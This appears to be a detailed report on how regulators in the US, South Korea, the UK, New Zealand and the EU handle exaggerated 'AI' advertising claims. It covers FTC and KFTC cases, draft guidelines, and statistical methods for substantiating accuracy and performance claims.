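In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set aside the Rytr order that December, with Rytr's consent. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives a legal reason as well as a political one. A firm can be liable for supplying the means of deception if it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC found that the 2024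 complaint alleged none of these. The complaint also did not allege that anyone had published a false review. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had dissented from the original case, arguing that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

This decision changed little for sellers who exaggerate. The order cites DoNotPay as the kind of case the FTC will keep bringing, and the FTC announced at the same time that it would hold to account those who deceive consumers about what their AI can do. It had filed the Air AI complaint a month after the Action Plan appeared. The theory itself then survived in a narrower form in the CMG case, where the FTC accused the two smaller firms of supplying CMG with misleading sales material, the first of the three situations in the Rytr order.

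The votes also suggest continuity. In these four cases they were unanimous, even as the number of commissioners fell from five to two. The commissioners approved the DoNotPay order and the Evolv settlement 5 to 0, the Workado settlement 3 to 0 and the Air AI settlement 2 to 0. Julia Solomon Ensor, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told CFO Dive that the Rytr decision is "not a free pass" for deceptive claims.

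### The proposed policy statement of 2026

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI, with comments open until the end of the month. The statement would have little effect on AI labels. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes a plan to use Section 5 against companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, and away from what users ask for or reasonably expect. For example, if a company sold a chatbot as a neutral research assistant but secretly trained it to favour one political party, the FTC could call the sale deceptive.

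The FTC proposed its policy statement on AI accuracy after an executive order directed it to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter their models' output to comply with state law. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the agency's earlier work, which dealt mostly with claims about what AI can do. In a comment for the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) approved of one part that bears on advertising, the confirmation that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. Sayyed cited DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado as cases in which the FTC had applied settled principles to new technology.

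The Federal Register published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, which had received 40 comments by late July. If the FTC adopts it, American sellers will have an official text on hidden steering but will still have nothing like the Green Guides for terms such as "AI-powered".

### Texas and the other states

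State attorneys general can bring cases under their own consumer-protection statutes, whatever the FTC's priorities. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 (a hallucination is a statement the AI has made up). The attorney general's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

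Customers cannot check a claim like this. To be 95% sure that the rate was below one in 100,000, a hospital would have to know what Pieces counted as a severe error and examine about 300,000 summaries without finding one. According to the tracking website State of AI, the settlement included no fine and imposed five years of monitoring and disclosure. Pieces objected that the attorney general had misrepresented the agreement, so the case did not establish how accurate the software was.

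Few other state cases concern claims of this kind. Texas has also investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek, but under the state's privacy law. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over its product's safety for children. These cases could lead to much stricter duties for AI companies without clarifying what an "AI" label means. The FTC's proposed statement, if it overrides any state laws, seems aimed at those that would change a model's output. A state's ordinary ban on deceptive advertising, such as the one Texas used against Pieces, does not require such changes.

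### Rulings by the advertising industry

The NAD, the advertising industry's self-regulator, has dealt more with claims about everyday products than the FTC has. In April 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop the words "available now" from its advertising for Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone. Some of those features were released months after the phone, and an improved Siri voice assistant had not been released. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but said it would comply.

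Microsoft's case, two months later, was about evidence. The company had advertised Copilot, its assistant for office work, by reporting that 67%, 70% and 75% of users said they were more productive after successive periods of use. Nobody disputed those answers, but the NAD decided that such a survey measures how productive people feel and could not support the message that they had become more productive. The writing program in the earlier example, which interrupts its user's train of thought, could get the same survey results while slowing the work down.

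Fleischaker lists the faults that recur in the NAD's AI decisions: features advertised before release, demonstrations that imply more than the product can consistently deliver, and productivity claims based on users' perceptions. The FTC's cases mostly miss these exaggerations by companies with real products. The NAD can address them because its cases cost little, but a seller that doesn't care about its standing in the industry can ignore the NAD's recommendations. Ignoring them carries some risk, because regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers read the decisions.

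### Lawsuits by competitors and buyers

Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trade marks and false advertising. Troutman Pepper Locke explains that if a claim is literally false, such as "AI-powered" on a product with no AI in it, the court can presume that it deceived consumers. The competitor then needs no survey to prove deception, and may win an order that stops the campaign before trial.

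If a rice-cooker maker printed "AI-assisted" on a cooker with a fixed heating programme, a rival whose own cooker contains a trained model could ask for the presumption. The seller would probably reply that "AI" has no agreed meaning. American courts don't treat an ambiguous claim as literally false, so the two sides would again be arguing over the definition, this time in court. If the cooker has a trained model that only dims the display, the label is literally true, and the rival would have to pay for a survey to show how buyers understood it. A rival whose own "AI" label has equally weak support would do better not to sue.

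Buyers can bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle one over the AI features it had advertised for its iPhones. That is about five times the 67 billion won fine that the KFTC proposed over similar advertisements in South Korea, and more than 100 times the $2.2 million that DoNotPay, accessiBe, Air AI and the three firms in the CMG case together agreed to pay the FTC. If 10 million buyers claimed a share, each would get only $25 before legal fees.

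Apple's settlement is the largest in the record and concerns a product that ordinary households buy. But the facts were unusually easy to establish because Apple had shown specific features on screen and given dates for them, and anyone with the phone could see that they were missing. A buyer who suspects that the AI in a cooker does nothing has no such evidence.

### Fraud and exaggeration

One objection to this record is that it catches fraud but leaves exaggeration alone, and many of the cases support that objection. More than half of the FTC's thirteen cases challenged schemes that would have been illegal even if the sellers had never mentioned AI. *Operation AI Comply* (2026), from the trade website Everything-PR, reports that the AI claim in Growth Cave was one of several allegations about a scheme that cost consumers nearly $50 million. Removing the word "AI" from the advertisements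 would have left most of the harm in place. The FTC says it is targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm".

The objection is too strong for the other cases. Evolv's scanners did detect weapons, Workado's model could classify academic text, and accessiBe's plug-in had some effect on most websites. These firms sold real products but overstated what they could do. The FTC argued partly that such firms lacked evidence for their claims, a theory that covers honest sellers with careless marketing as well as fraudsters.

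Each of these claims was precise, using a number or an absolute word, such as "98 percent", "all weapons" or "any website", that an investigator could check against results. Atleson draws the same line for productivity claims. Saying that a tool will make workers more productive may count as puffery, but saying that output will rise by a certain amount invites a request for proof. A seller could reasonably conclude from these cases that vaguer claims are safer. "AI-assisted" is a very vague factual claim, and no American regulator has yet tested it.

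Such a label can still do a lot of harm in total. If a maker sells 100,000 cookers at 40,000 won extra for AI that does nothing useful, buyers lose 4 billion won, or about $3 million at the exchange rate implied by the Apple fine. That exceeds the combined payments in the four FTC cases just mentioned. But each buyer loses about $30, few notice, and none complains.

All seven cases in the table ended in settlements, so no court decided what a reasonable buyer understands by "AI" or how much testing a 98% claim needs. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Each order binds only the firms that signed it, and a cooker maker can learn from Workado's order only that the FTC objects to accuracy figures without a matching test. South Korea's 2025 check of online marketplaces also involved no court, but it found 20 suspect "AI" labels in three months, more than the FTC has found in two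 years of bringing cases.

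## Advertising guidance written for AI, in South Korea and elsewhere

After its 2025 check of online marketplaces, the KFTC began writing rules for AI advertising. The 20 suspected cases show that empty "AI" labels had reached the country's main online shops, but estimating how common they were would require a count of all the advertisements officials examined. Because the sellers voluntarily corrected or removed the advertisements, the KFTC did not have to decide in a formal case what distinguishes AI from sensor control.

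When the KFTC published the results on 7 November 2025, it promised a guideline in 2026 and further monitoring with the Korea Consumer Agency, MLex reported. Several smaller measures came first. Lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko report in an article for the legal directory Chambers that the KFTC set up a monitoring team for labels and advertisements on 23 March 2026. Its disclosure rules for AI-generated people took effect on 1 June, and higher fines for repeat offenders followed in July. Under the disclosure rules, a blog post must mention the virtual person in its title or opening lines, and a video must show the disclosure beside the figure while it is on screen. Even with the disclosure, an advertisement may be unlawful if an AI-generated customer describes results that nobody had.

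### One evidence rule for AI and environmental claims

For product labels, the most important Korean text is the KFTC's notice on substantiation, which sets out how the KFTC requests and reviews the evidence behind an advertisement. The KFTC proposed amendments on 23 June 2026, and the amended notice took effect on 3 September. The Lee & Ko lawyers write that the notice had not changed substantively since 2015. The earlier version already listed the claims for which the KFTC could demand evidence, which were claims about effects on the human body, safety or the environment, about performance and quality, and about anything else that strongly influences buyers.

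In the June draft, the KFTC added new technology to the group that held safety and the environment. AI claims and environmental claims go through the same procedure:

- The KFTC asks the seller for the evidence.
- The seller has 15 days to submit it, as under the old notice.
- A seller who can't meet the deadline for a listed reason, such as a fire, a merger, bankruptcy proceedings or the seizure of its records, gets up to 15 more days after the obstacle ends. The old limit was 30.
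- If the deadline passes and the advertisement is still running, the KFTC can order the seller to stop it until the evidence arrives.

The Fair Labeling and Advertising Act already allowed the KFTC to suspend advertisements. The amendment makes this consequence explicit, and 헤럴드경제 summarised the principle as "substantiate first, advertise later".

The 15-day limit affects the two kinds of claim differently. A firm that advertises a lower carbon footprint without having measured it can't collect data from foreign suppliers in two weeks, so it has to do the work before advertising or lose the advertisement. A firm that advertises a 98% accurate dictation program could run the 190 trials from the earlier example in an afternoon, after the KFTC's letter arrived. To make that firm test before advertising, the KFTC would have to check the date of the test as well as the result.

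It is less clear whether the notice covers a bare label. MLex's *South Korea requires businesses to substantiate AI-related advertising claims* (2026) describes a duty on businesses that advertise the performance of products using AI. Financial News describes a broader duty, which applies when a seller advertises that it has used AI or another new technology. A cooker labelled "AI-assisted" with no further promise might fall outside the amendment on the first reading, but on the second its maker needs evidence for the label itself. Shin & Kim took the broader view of the June draft and advised clients that the KFTC could demand proof at any time that a product really uses AI. The broader reading also fits the Act better, since the Act makes sellers responsible for proving all factual claims.

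The amendment also removed a limit that would have benefited sellers of cheap electronics. The old notice applied mainly to national advertising on television and radio and in newspapers and magazines. The KFTC's proposal dropped that restriction, so the notice now covers a product page on Coupang as clearly as a television commercial. All 20 cases in the 2025 check came from online marketplaces.

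A seller can submit test results, surveys, expert opinions or academic literature, but the form alone doesn't make the evidence sufficient. According to Shin & Kim, the KFTC also considers the tester's independence and expertise, the soundness of the method and sample, and whether the evidence bears directly on the claim. The skin app's clinic test from the earlier example would probably fail on the last point. Independence is harder to apply to a claim that a product contains AI. The engineers who built a cooker know best whether it contains a trained model, and their design documents are the natural evidence. An outside laboratory could confirm the documents by examining the software, but requiring this for every label would add a cost to the one kind of AI claim that is cheap to prove.

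### The draft AI guideline

The KFTC released its draft guideline on AI advertising on 22 October 2026 and took comments until 11 November. The draft applies four principles of existing advertising law to AI: truthfulness, completeness, fairness and the ability to prove a claim. It sorts unlawful AI advertisements into false or exaggerated claims, deceptive omissions, unfair comparisons and disparagement of rivals.

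Most AI washing falls under the first type. 류 reported that the KFTC looks at what the technology does in the product, so an advertisement may be false or exaggerated if it suggests that the main functions depend on AI when the AI does only simple or auxiliary work.

An "AI" label on the earlier rice cooker whose model only dims the display would probably fail this test. For the cooker whose model adjusts the last ten minutes of heating, "AI-assisted cooking" would be fair, but "Cooked by AI" might still be an exaggeration, because a fixed programme controls the rest of the heating.

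The draft therefore gives that cooker's maker a reason to choose the weaker label. It is less helpful for deciding when AI stops being auxiliary. If the ten minutes determine whether the rice comes out well, the maker could argue that the model does the important part, and neither the share of cooking time nor the number of functions would refute this. The KFTC would need evidence of how the rice turns out with the model switched off.

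The robot vacuum cleaner that needs an app to recognise objects illustrates the second type, deceptive omission. The third type covers a seller who claims to be several times better than rivals without an objective standard, or who hides that a figure comes from laboratory conditions. The fourth covers a seller who calls older technology "outdated" or "fake" without grounds while praising its own AI as "perfect". A maker of good conventional thermostats could use that part of the draft against an AI rival.

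The KFTC illustrates the types with 16 hypothetical cases covering electrical and household goods, food, cosmetics, and educational, legal and financial services. 양 reports that the KFTC adapted them from real consultations and investigations. Some involve deceptive advertisements made with AI for products that do not claim to use it. In one, an AI-generated plastic surgeon recommends an ordinary food for removing ageing cells. In another, a deepfake of a real investment expert promises high returns. An evidence duty for AI claims would not cover the deepfake, although the advertiser would still need evidence for the promised returns.

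The draft applies the same distinction between decoration and evidence to AI-generated pictures. An AI-generated kitchen behind a rice cooker probably has little effect on whether people buy it. If the bowl of rice in front of the cooker is also AI-generated, buyers may think it shows what the cooker produces, so the seller should disclose how it made the picture.

The draft ends with an eight-item checklist, in four steps, for sellers to use before an advertisement appears. Sellers check whether the product really uses AI, whether they have presented another company's technology as their own, whether they have stated which part uses AI and under what conditions it works, and whether they can prove their performance claims. The check on other companies' technology suits a market in which small companies build apps on models they license. Such a company may know less than its supplier about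 how the model performs, and customers can't tell this from the words "our AI" on its website.

The draft is not binding. The KFTC presents it as an application of existing law that creates no new duties. To act against a seller who fails the checklist, the KFTC would still have to show that the advertisement broke the Act. After the comment period, it planned to consult other ministries before issuing the final text, so the October wording may change. It also plans regular revisions as the technology develops and its own decisions accumulate, which would keep the guidance from becoming outdated, as the FTC's Green Guides have.

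One Korean rule in this area has legal force of its own. Since 27 November 2026, advertisements for food, cosmetics and medicines may not feature AI-generated doctors or other experts who appear to recommend the product. A regulator can usually apply this ban by looking at who appears in the advertisement, without finding out what the product does. There is no equivalent flat ban on claims about AI in a product.

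### Apple and the existing law

The largest Korean case so far does not depend on any of the new texts. The KFTC's investigators sent Apple their report on its iPhone 16 advertising on 24 November 2026. The report covers nine AI features that Apple advertised on its website between September 2024 and March 2025, before the marketplace check started. According to Lee, Apple promised that Siri would understand a user's personal context in Korean from early April 2025, but the feature arrived in October 2026, about 18 months late. The investigators concluded that Apple had concealed, played down or left out information about when features would be available. Besides the fine, they recommended an order against similar conduct and an order to disclose the finding publicly.

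The allegation fits the draft guideline's second type because it concerns what Apple omitted. But even if the KFTC accepts the investigators' view, the case would be of little use as a precedent for an "AI-assisted" cooker. Nobody disputes that Siri uses AI, and the KFTC can establish the delay by comparing two dates. In a dispute over a cooker, the KFTC would have to decide what the software does and whether that amounts to AI.

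### The environmental guideline beside the AI draft

Five weeks after the AI draft, on 30 November 2026, the KFTC and the climate ministry published a joint guideline on environmental advertising. Until then, firms had to follow both the KFTC's review guidelines under the Fair Labeling and Advertising Act and a separate ministry notice under the law on environmental technology and industry. According to the joint announcement, a working group of officials, businesses, consumers and academics combined the two into one text with eight principles, criteria for 13 types of claim and a checklist for each type.

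| Point | Environmental guideline | Draft AI guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and evidence | Among its eight principles | Among its four principles |
| A claim about a part | Some recycled fibre does not make a garment "eco-friendly clothing" | A minor AI function does not make the whole product run on AI |
| Comparisons | The seller states the baseline for an improvement | The seller states the test conditions and an objective standard |
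| Vague praise | "Eco-friendly" has criteria of its own | "Best" and "perfect" need objective grounds |
| Life cycle | The seller considers effects over the product's whole life | No counterpart reported |
| Seals | The seller states who issued a seal and what it covers | No counterpart reported |
| Legal force | Advisory | Advisory |

The closest match concerns claims that are true of only part of a product. Suppose a jacket weighs 800 grams, its outer fabric weighs 300 grams, and half of that fabric is recycled polyester. The recycled material then makes up 150 grams, or about 19% of the jacket. Calling it an "eco-friendly jacket" hides this, and "50% recycled polyester" is almost as misleading unless the seller specifies the outer fabric. The environmental guideline therefore requires sellers to state both the part and the percentage. The headline of Edaily's *생활용품에 '친환경' 대신 '겉감에 폴리에스터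 OO%'로* (2026) replaces "eco-friendly" with the outer fabric and its percentage of polyester.

Only half of that rule can be applied in the AI draft. A cooker maker can name the part, as in "AI adjusts the last ten minutes of heating", but can't give a sensible percentage. A model's share of a cooker's work has no agreed unit, unlike recycled polyester, which can be measured by weight. Counting minutes, functions or lines of code could give three different answers.

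Under both texts, a seller also must not present an improvement in one part of a process as an improvement in the whole. If a factory cuts the emissions of its dyeing process by 20% and dyeing causes a tenth of the emissions from production, total production emissions fall by 2%. Under the environmental guideline, the KFTC may treat an advertisement that presents the 20% as a reduction across production as unfair. Similarly, an AI seller might advertise a faster result in one step of a task as though the whole task had become faster. The AI draft would cover this through its rules on scope and test conditions.

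Two parts of the environmental guideline have no obvious counterpart in 류 and 양's accounts of the AI draft. The first is the life-cycle principle, which makes sellers consider a product's effects before and after the buyer has it. An AI version would have to treat time differently, because the software in a cooker or an app may change after purchase. A seller who measured the accuracy of last year's model could satisfy every reported item on the AI checklist when the advertisement first appeared, yet an update a month later could make the claim wrong.

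The second is the treatment of seals. A seller who prints an environmental mark must state who issued it and whether it covers the product, a component or a process. The reported draft has no such detailed criteria for AI marks and certificates. But the June proposal for the evidence notice listed marks and certifications for new technology among its examples, so a maker that put an "AI certified" badge on a cooker would still have to be ready to show what the badge meant.

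Offsets are a third difference, but the AI draft hardly needs a rule about them. The KFTC warns that a seller may be acting unfairly if it advertises a product as having no emissions when all it has done is buy carbon credits. This warning is softer than the EU's blacklist entry under Directive 2024/825, because the KFTC would still judge each advertisement individually.

The AI draft, in turn, gives more prominence to the conditions a product needs to work at all, such as the vacuum cleaner's app. An AI product's performance can depend on the buyer's phone, language or lighting, whereas a jacket's recycled fibre content is the same for every buyer. The draft's checklist also covers borrowed technology.

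Both texts are advisory, but environmental claims have a longer history of rules. Climate Change Laws of the World's *Guidelines for Environmental Labelling and Advertising* (2023) classifies the KFTC's earlier environmental guidelines as binding subsidiary legislation. The new joint text explains the criteria without deciding whether any particular advertisement is illegal, so an investigator still applies the underlying laws. Shin & Kim report that the KFTC partially revised its environmental guidelines in December 2016 and proposed a fuller revision in June 2023. The 2023 proposal drew on research for the Korea Consumer Agency and added the self-assessment checklist. The AI draft already has a checklist, but so far it relies on the general Act, the evidence notice and a small number of cases that sellers settled by editing their pages.

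This complicates the Korean example. The KFTC applies one evidence procedure to AI and environmental claims, but its guidance on wording is separate, and that guidance took more than ten years and a second agency to cover 13 types of environmental claim. The KFTC could extend the evidence procedure to AI with a few lines in a notice because the procedure doesn't depend on what a claim is about.

### Britain and New Zealand

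The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) also has one evidence rule and separate guidance for different subjects. Its *Greenspeaking with confidence* applies the rule to environmental advertising through five principles: advertisers should consider how consumers will understand a claim, hold adequate evidence before making it, avoid overstating benefits, make claims and qualifications clear, and be open about their initiatives and ambitions.

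The first four would need hardly any rewriting for an "AI-assisted" label. The last deals with a problem that Apple's advertising raised. A feature promised for next spring resembles a plan to reach zero emissions by 2040, because in both cases the buyer pays now for something the seller intends to do later. The main difference is that the phone's owner will know within months whether the feature arrived.

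In August 2026 the ASA issued guidance on advertisements for AI assistants. These products clearly use AI, so the ASA doesn't need to define the term, which is an advantage over the Korean approach. The questions about an assistant are how accurate it is, how much time it saves and whether the advertised features exist. But the maker of a heated mat still lacks a definition, and guidance on assistants can't provide one. The general code covers the mat, so if a rival or customer complained about its label, the ASA could rule on whether the mat uses AI. Since the ASA can't impose fines, a ruling would help mostly by giving other sellers a published example.

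New Zealand issued guidance in November 2026, but its Fair Trading Act had already prohibited businesses since 2014 from making claims without reasonable grounds at the time, even if the claims turn out to be true. A New Zealand seller of an "AI-assisted" cooker who never checked what the software does would be at risk even if the cooker contained a trained model. In South Korea, missing evidence alone leads only to suspension of the advertisement.

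### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, one week after it announced it would withdraw the Green Claims Directive. The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). It matters to AI labels even where it does not mention them, because it could keep, change or drop the UCPD's general ban, evidence provision and blacklist.

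The act's effect on sellers of AI products depends largely on whether its list of banned practices names AI claims. If the list included an unexplained "AI-assisted" label, an authority would no longer have to prove how buyers understood it. The same is already true of an unexplained "eco-friendly" label.

The proposal has to pass both the European Parliament and the Council, and either can amend it. Both institutions adopted positions on the Green Claims Directive and it still failed, so sellers would be unwise to plan around the proposed text. Meanwhile, the UCPD still applies. Its general ban covers EU sellers of both "AI-assisted" and "eco-friendly" cookers, but its blacklist covers only the "eco-friendly" claim.

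## What evidence would support an AI claim

The KFTC considers whether a seller's evidence bears directly on the claim, so the relevant evidence for an AI product depends on the kind of claim. A washing machine's design documents can show that it contains a trained model, but not that the model saves electricity.

### Presence and role claims

A presence claim needs a technical description that an outside engineer could check against the product. It should name the model, list its inputs and outputs, and explain how the product uses the outputs. One page would be enough for the rice cooker whose model adjusts the last ten minutes of heating.

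The description has to cover the advertised function. Lustigman and Greenbaum describe a challenge at the NAD to Horizon Brands' "AI-powered" baby monitor, the Tiny Traveler. The monitor contained an AI chip, which supported the claim that it used AI but not everything else in the advertising. The NAD recommended that the company explain the limits of the monitor's "emotion detection" and "motion detection" and stop claiming that it could ensure a baby's safety.

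A role claim needs a comparison with the AI switched off. The cooker's maker could start by cooking 200 pots of rice and recording, for each pot, the heat the model set and the heat the fixed programme would have set. If the settings differ in only six pots, the model hardly assists. If they differ in 150, the maker still has to find out whether anyone can taste the difference.

Food laboratories use a triangle test to check whether people can taste a difference between two versions of a dish. Each taster gets three bowls, two cooked one way and one the other, and picks the odd one out. Guessing succeeds a third of the time, so 60 tasters who noticed no difference would average 20 correct answers. By the usual 5% standard, the maker would need at least 27 correct answers to support a claim that people can taste the difference.

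The result also depends on what the cooker runs when the model is off. If the engineers disable the model and put nothing in its place, the rice will cook badly and the AI will look essential. A fair test compares the model with the best fixed programme the maker could have installed instead, which is normally the one in its cheaper cooker.

A seller whose service combines AI with staff can use its own records to show the AI's role. Lustigman and Greenbaum give the example of "AI-powered customer service" in which the AI only suggests replies and employees review them before sending. The company could count how many suggestions its employees sent unchanged, how many they edited and how many they discarded.

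### Performance claims

A seller should decide the details of a test before running it. A program with a true accuracy of 95% will score 98% or better on a 100-item test about 12% of the time by luck alone. A seller that runs ten such tests on fresh samples has a 72% chance of getting at least one score that high, and could then advertise that score and leave out the other nine. To prevent this, the seller has to write down in advance which inputs it will use and how many, what counts as a correct answer, and which version of the product it will test. It then has to report the result, whatever it is.

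The number of inputs matters too, as an invented example shows. A company sells a program that picks out complaints from customers' emails. It tests the program on 100 emails from a clothing shop, and the program classifies 98 of them correctly. Another 100 emails would probably give a slightly different score, so the company needs a range of true accuracies that fit the result. Statisticians call this a 95% confidence interval. The Wilson method, a common way to calculate one, uses this formula:

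(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of emails, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 98 correct answers out of 100, the formula gives 96.2% plus or minus 3.2 points, or about 93% to 99%, so the program could make anywhere from about one to seven mistakes per 100 emails. With 980 correct out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 97% to 99%, and "98% accurate" becomes a fair summary.

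Both intervals hold only for emails like those in the test. A hospital's patients complain about different things in different words, so testing another 10,000 emails from the clothing shop would provide no evidence about the hospital's emails.

Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. If only 2 in 100 emails are complaints, a program that never flags anything is 98% accurate. The company should report how many complaints the program catches and how many other emails it flags by mistake. That takes a large sample, because 1,000 emails would contain only 20 complaints. If the program caught 19 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%.

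The company might instead run the program ten times on the same 100 emails and call that 1,000 results. This confuses two measures that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates in *New Report*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers care about generalized accuracy because their own emails were not in the test. If the program always gives the same answer to the same email, the nine extra runs add no information, and the interval stays at 93% to 99%.

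NIST compared 22 language models and found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. A seller that bases a "more accurate than our rival" claim on such a difference has shown only that its product did better on the benchmark's own questions.

Products with the same accuracy can also fail in different ways. In NIST's study, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. When asked the same question repeatedly, they answered more consistently on the table problems than on the logic problems. A customer who asks twice and gets different answers knows to be careful, but gets no warning if the product gives the same wrong answer every time.

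### Comparison and outcome claims

In another invented example, a washing machine maker wants to print "20% less energy with AI Wash" on the carton. Its engineers prepare 40 pairs of loads matched for weight, fabrics and dirt. They wash one load of each pair with the AI mode on and the other with it off, toss a coin to decide which goes first, and read the electricity meter after each wash.

The AI mode uses 12% less energy on average, with an interval of 8% to 16%. If the saving varies across the 40 pairs with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, the standard error is about 2 points (12.5 divided by the square root of 40), and the interval extends about two standard errors either way. The 20% on the carton is well outside the interval, so the test does not support the label. "12% less energy in our tests" would be fair, and "at least 8%" would be cautious.

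A claim of "up to 20%" would be literally true, because with that much variation, roughly a quarter of the pairs would show a saving of 20% or more. But a buyer who expects a saving close to 20% will usually be disappointed.

Forty pairs are enough because the loads are matched. If the engineers had washed 40 random loads with the AI and 40 others without it, and energy use varied by 30% from load to load, the interval for the savings would have run from about minus 1% to 25%. The same number of washes could not have ruled out that the AI saves nothing. The engineers also need to check that the clothes come out equally clean, since a machine can save energy by washing in cooler water.

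These washes show what the machine does in a laboratory, but a household's bill also depends on how people use the machine. If a family chooses the AI mode for half of its washing, its saving falls to about 6%. A claim about the bill, or about time saved, therefore needs a controlled trial that randomly assigns users to wash with or without the AI.

Protzmann warns that regulators may in some cases expect benchmarks or outside evaluations for performance claims. Microsoft's Copilot advertising relied instead on users' impressions of their own productivity.

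Suppose a seller believes its writing program saves five minutes on a letter that takes an hour to write. If writing times vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a trial needs about 250 people with the program and 250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving. The trial can remove much of that variation by having each person write two different letters and use the program for one of them, chosen at random. If the difference between a person's two times has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, about 35 people are enough.

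The trial has to count the time people spend correcting the program's mistakes. It also has to include the results of people who gave up on the program halfway through, because otherwise it measures the saving only among people the program suited.

### When an update makes the evidence stale

Environmental evidence can go out of date, for example when a bottle maker changes its plastic supplier, but that change affects only later bottles. An update can change an AI product the buyer already owns. A test of version 3 is still good evidence about version 3, but it may not support an advertisement that now describes version 4.

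Lustigman and Greenbaum recommend that firms keep a record for each material AI claim that lists its exact wording, where it appears, the product or feature, the evidence, any limitations, who is responsible and the date of the last review. An AI seller should also record the model version, its settings and the inputs it tested, so it can tell which claims to retest when it changes the model, its instructions or the amount of computation it allows.

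Software is easy to retest. By the calculation in the section on buyers' tests, about 190 inputs are enough to catch a fall from 98% to 95% four times out of five. If the seller reuses the same inputs every time, however, developers will fix the particular failures they have seen, and the score will rise faster than the product improves. The seller can avoid this by hiding the test inputs from the developers and replacing some of them before each round.

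Claims on cartons are harder to keep accurate because they can't be edited once the cartons are in shops. The washing machine's maker could print a lower figure than it measured, such as "at least 5%", and withhold any update that falls below it. It could also print the software version and test date next to the claim.

### Suppliers' figures and public benchmarks

Many sellers build on a model that another company trained. The model's technical documents may be good evidence that the product uses AI. Its accuracy figures are weaker evidence about the finished product, because the seller chooses the settings and customers supply the inputs.

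Suppose a supplier's model reads 98% of the fields on a receipt correctly, and an app needs the shop, the date and the total. If the errors are independent, the app gets all three right on only about 94% of receipts. A customer would count the other 6% as failures, which is about three times the supplier's 2% error rate.

Lustigman and Greenbaum warn sellers against relying on a supplier's marketing. They advise sellers to write contracts that require technical documentation, test reports and notice of material changes, but add that contract terms don't replace an understanding of the product. A supplier's test report, together with results from running a few hundred of the seller's own inputs through the finished app, would be much stronger evidence than a brochure or a contract. Without notice of changes, the seller might not know when to repeat the test.

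Public benchmark results support claims about how a model performs on that benchmark. They can support a claim about a product only if the product uses the same model version at the same settings, and customers ask questions like those in the benchmark. A homework app for school mathematics might come close to meeting these conditions. The claim "Built on the top-ranked model" could be literally true of any app that licenses the model, even one that performs poorly.

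NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program, launched in July 2026, tests models on data that NIST keeps private. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and states that the results are not an endorsement of a product. The first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so a good score on any of them would be poor evidence for claims about a shopping assistant.

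Princeton researchers reached a related conclusion about AI agents after evaluating 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. In comments to NIST, they called their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of reports of a gap between benchmark scores and results in real use.

### Standards and laboratories

If every seller designs its own test, buyers can't compare the results. A common standard would solve this, and standards bodies are writing many for AI. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two global standards bodies, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The European committee, run by CEN and CENELEC, had published 18 and was developing 35.

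| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Choosing tests for an AI system according to its risks | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring models that classify, predict, group or recommend | Draft, to replace a 2022 specification |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating the accuracy of language systems | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 (Europe) | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | In development in July 2026 |
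| ISO/IEC 42007 | Designing certification schemes for AI systems | Draft; German comment period ended on 3 November 2026 |
| EN 18286 (Europe) | Quality management at firms that provide high-risk AI | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmark tests of language models | Draft; comments ended on 31 March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical methods for benchmark results | Published February 2026 |
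| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing an assessment for a particular organisation | Draft; comments ended on 6 October 2026 |

The published texts mostly explain how to organise testing or manage a company. ISO (2025) gives requirements and guidance for applying established software-testing standards to AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. A company that sells hiring software could follow EN 18286 and still exaggerate the software's accuracy in an advertisement.

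The documents most relevant to accuracy claims are less far along. ISO lists the general standard for measuring performance as a draft, and the standards for language and vision were still in development in July. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents its advice as preliminary. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government business, the draft recommends using confidence intervals or standard errors and considering whether a test reflects real use, and notes that higher reasoning effort can inflate performance. Sellers could already follow this advice.

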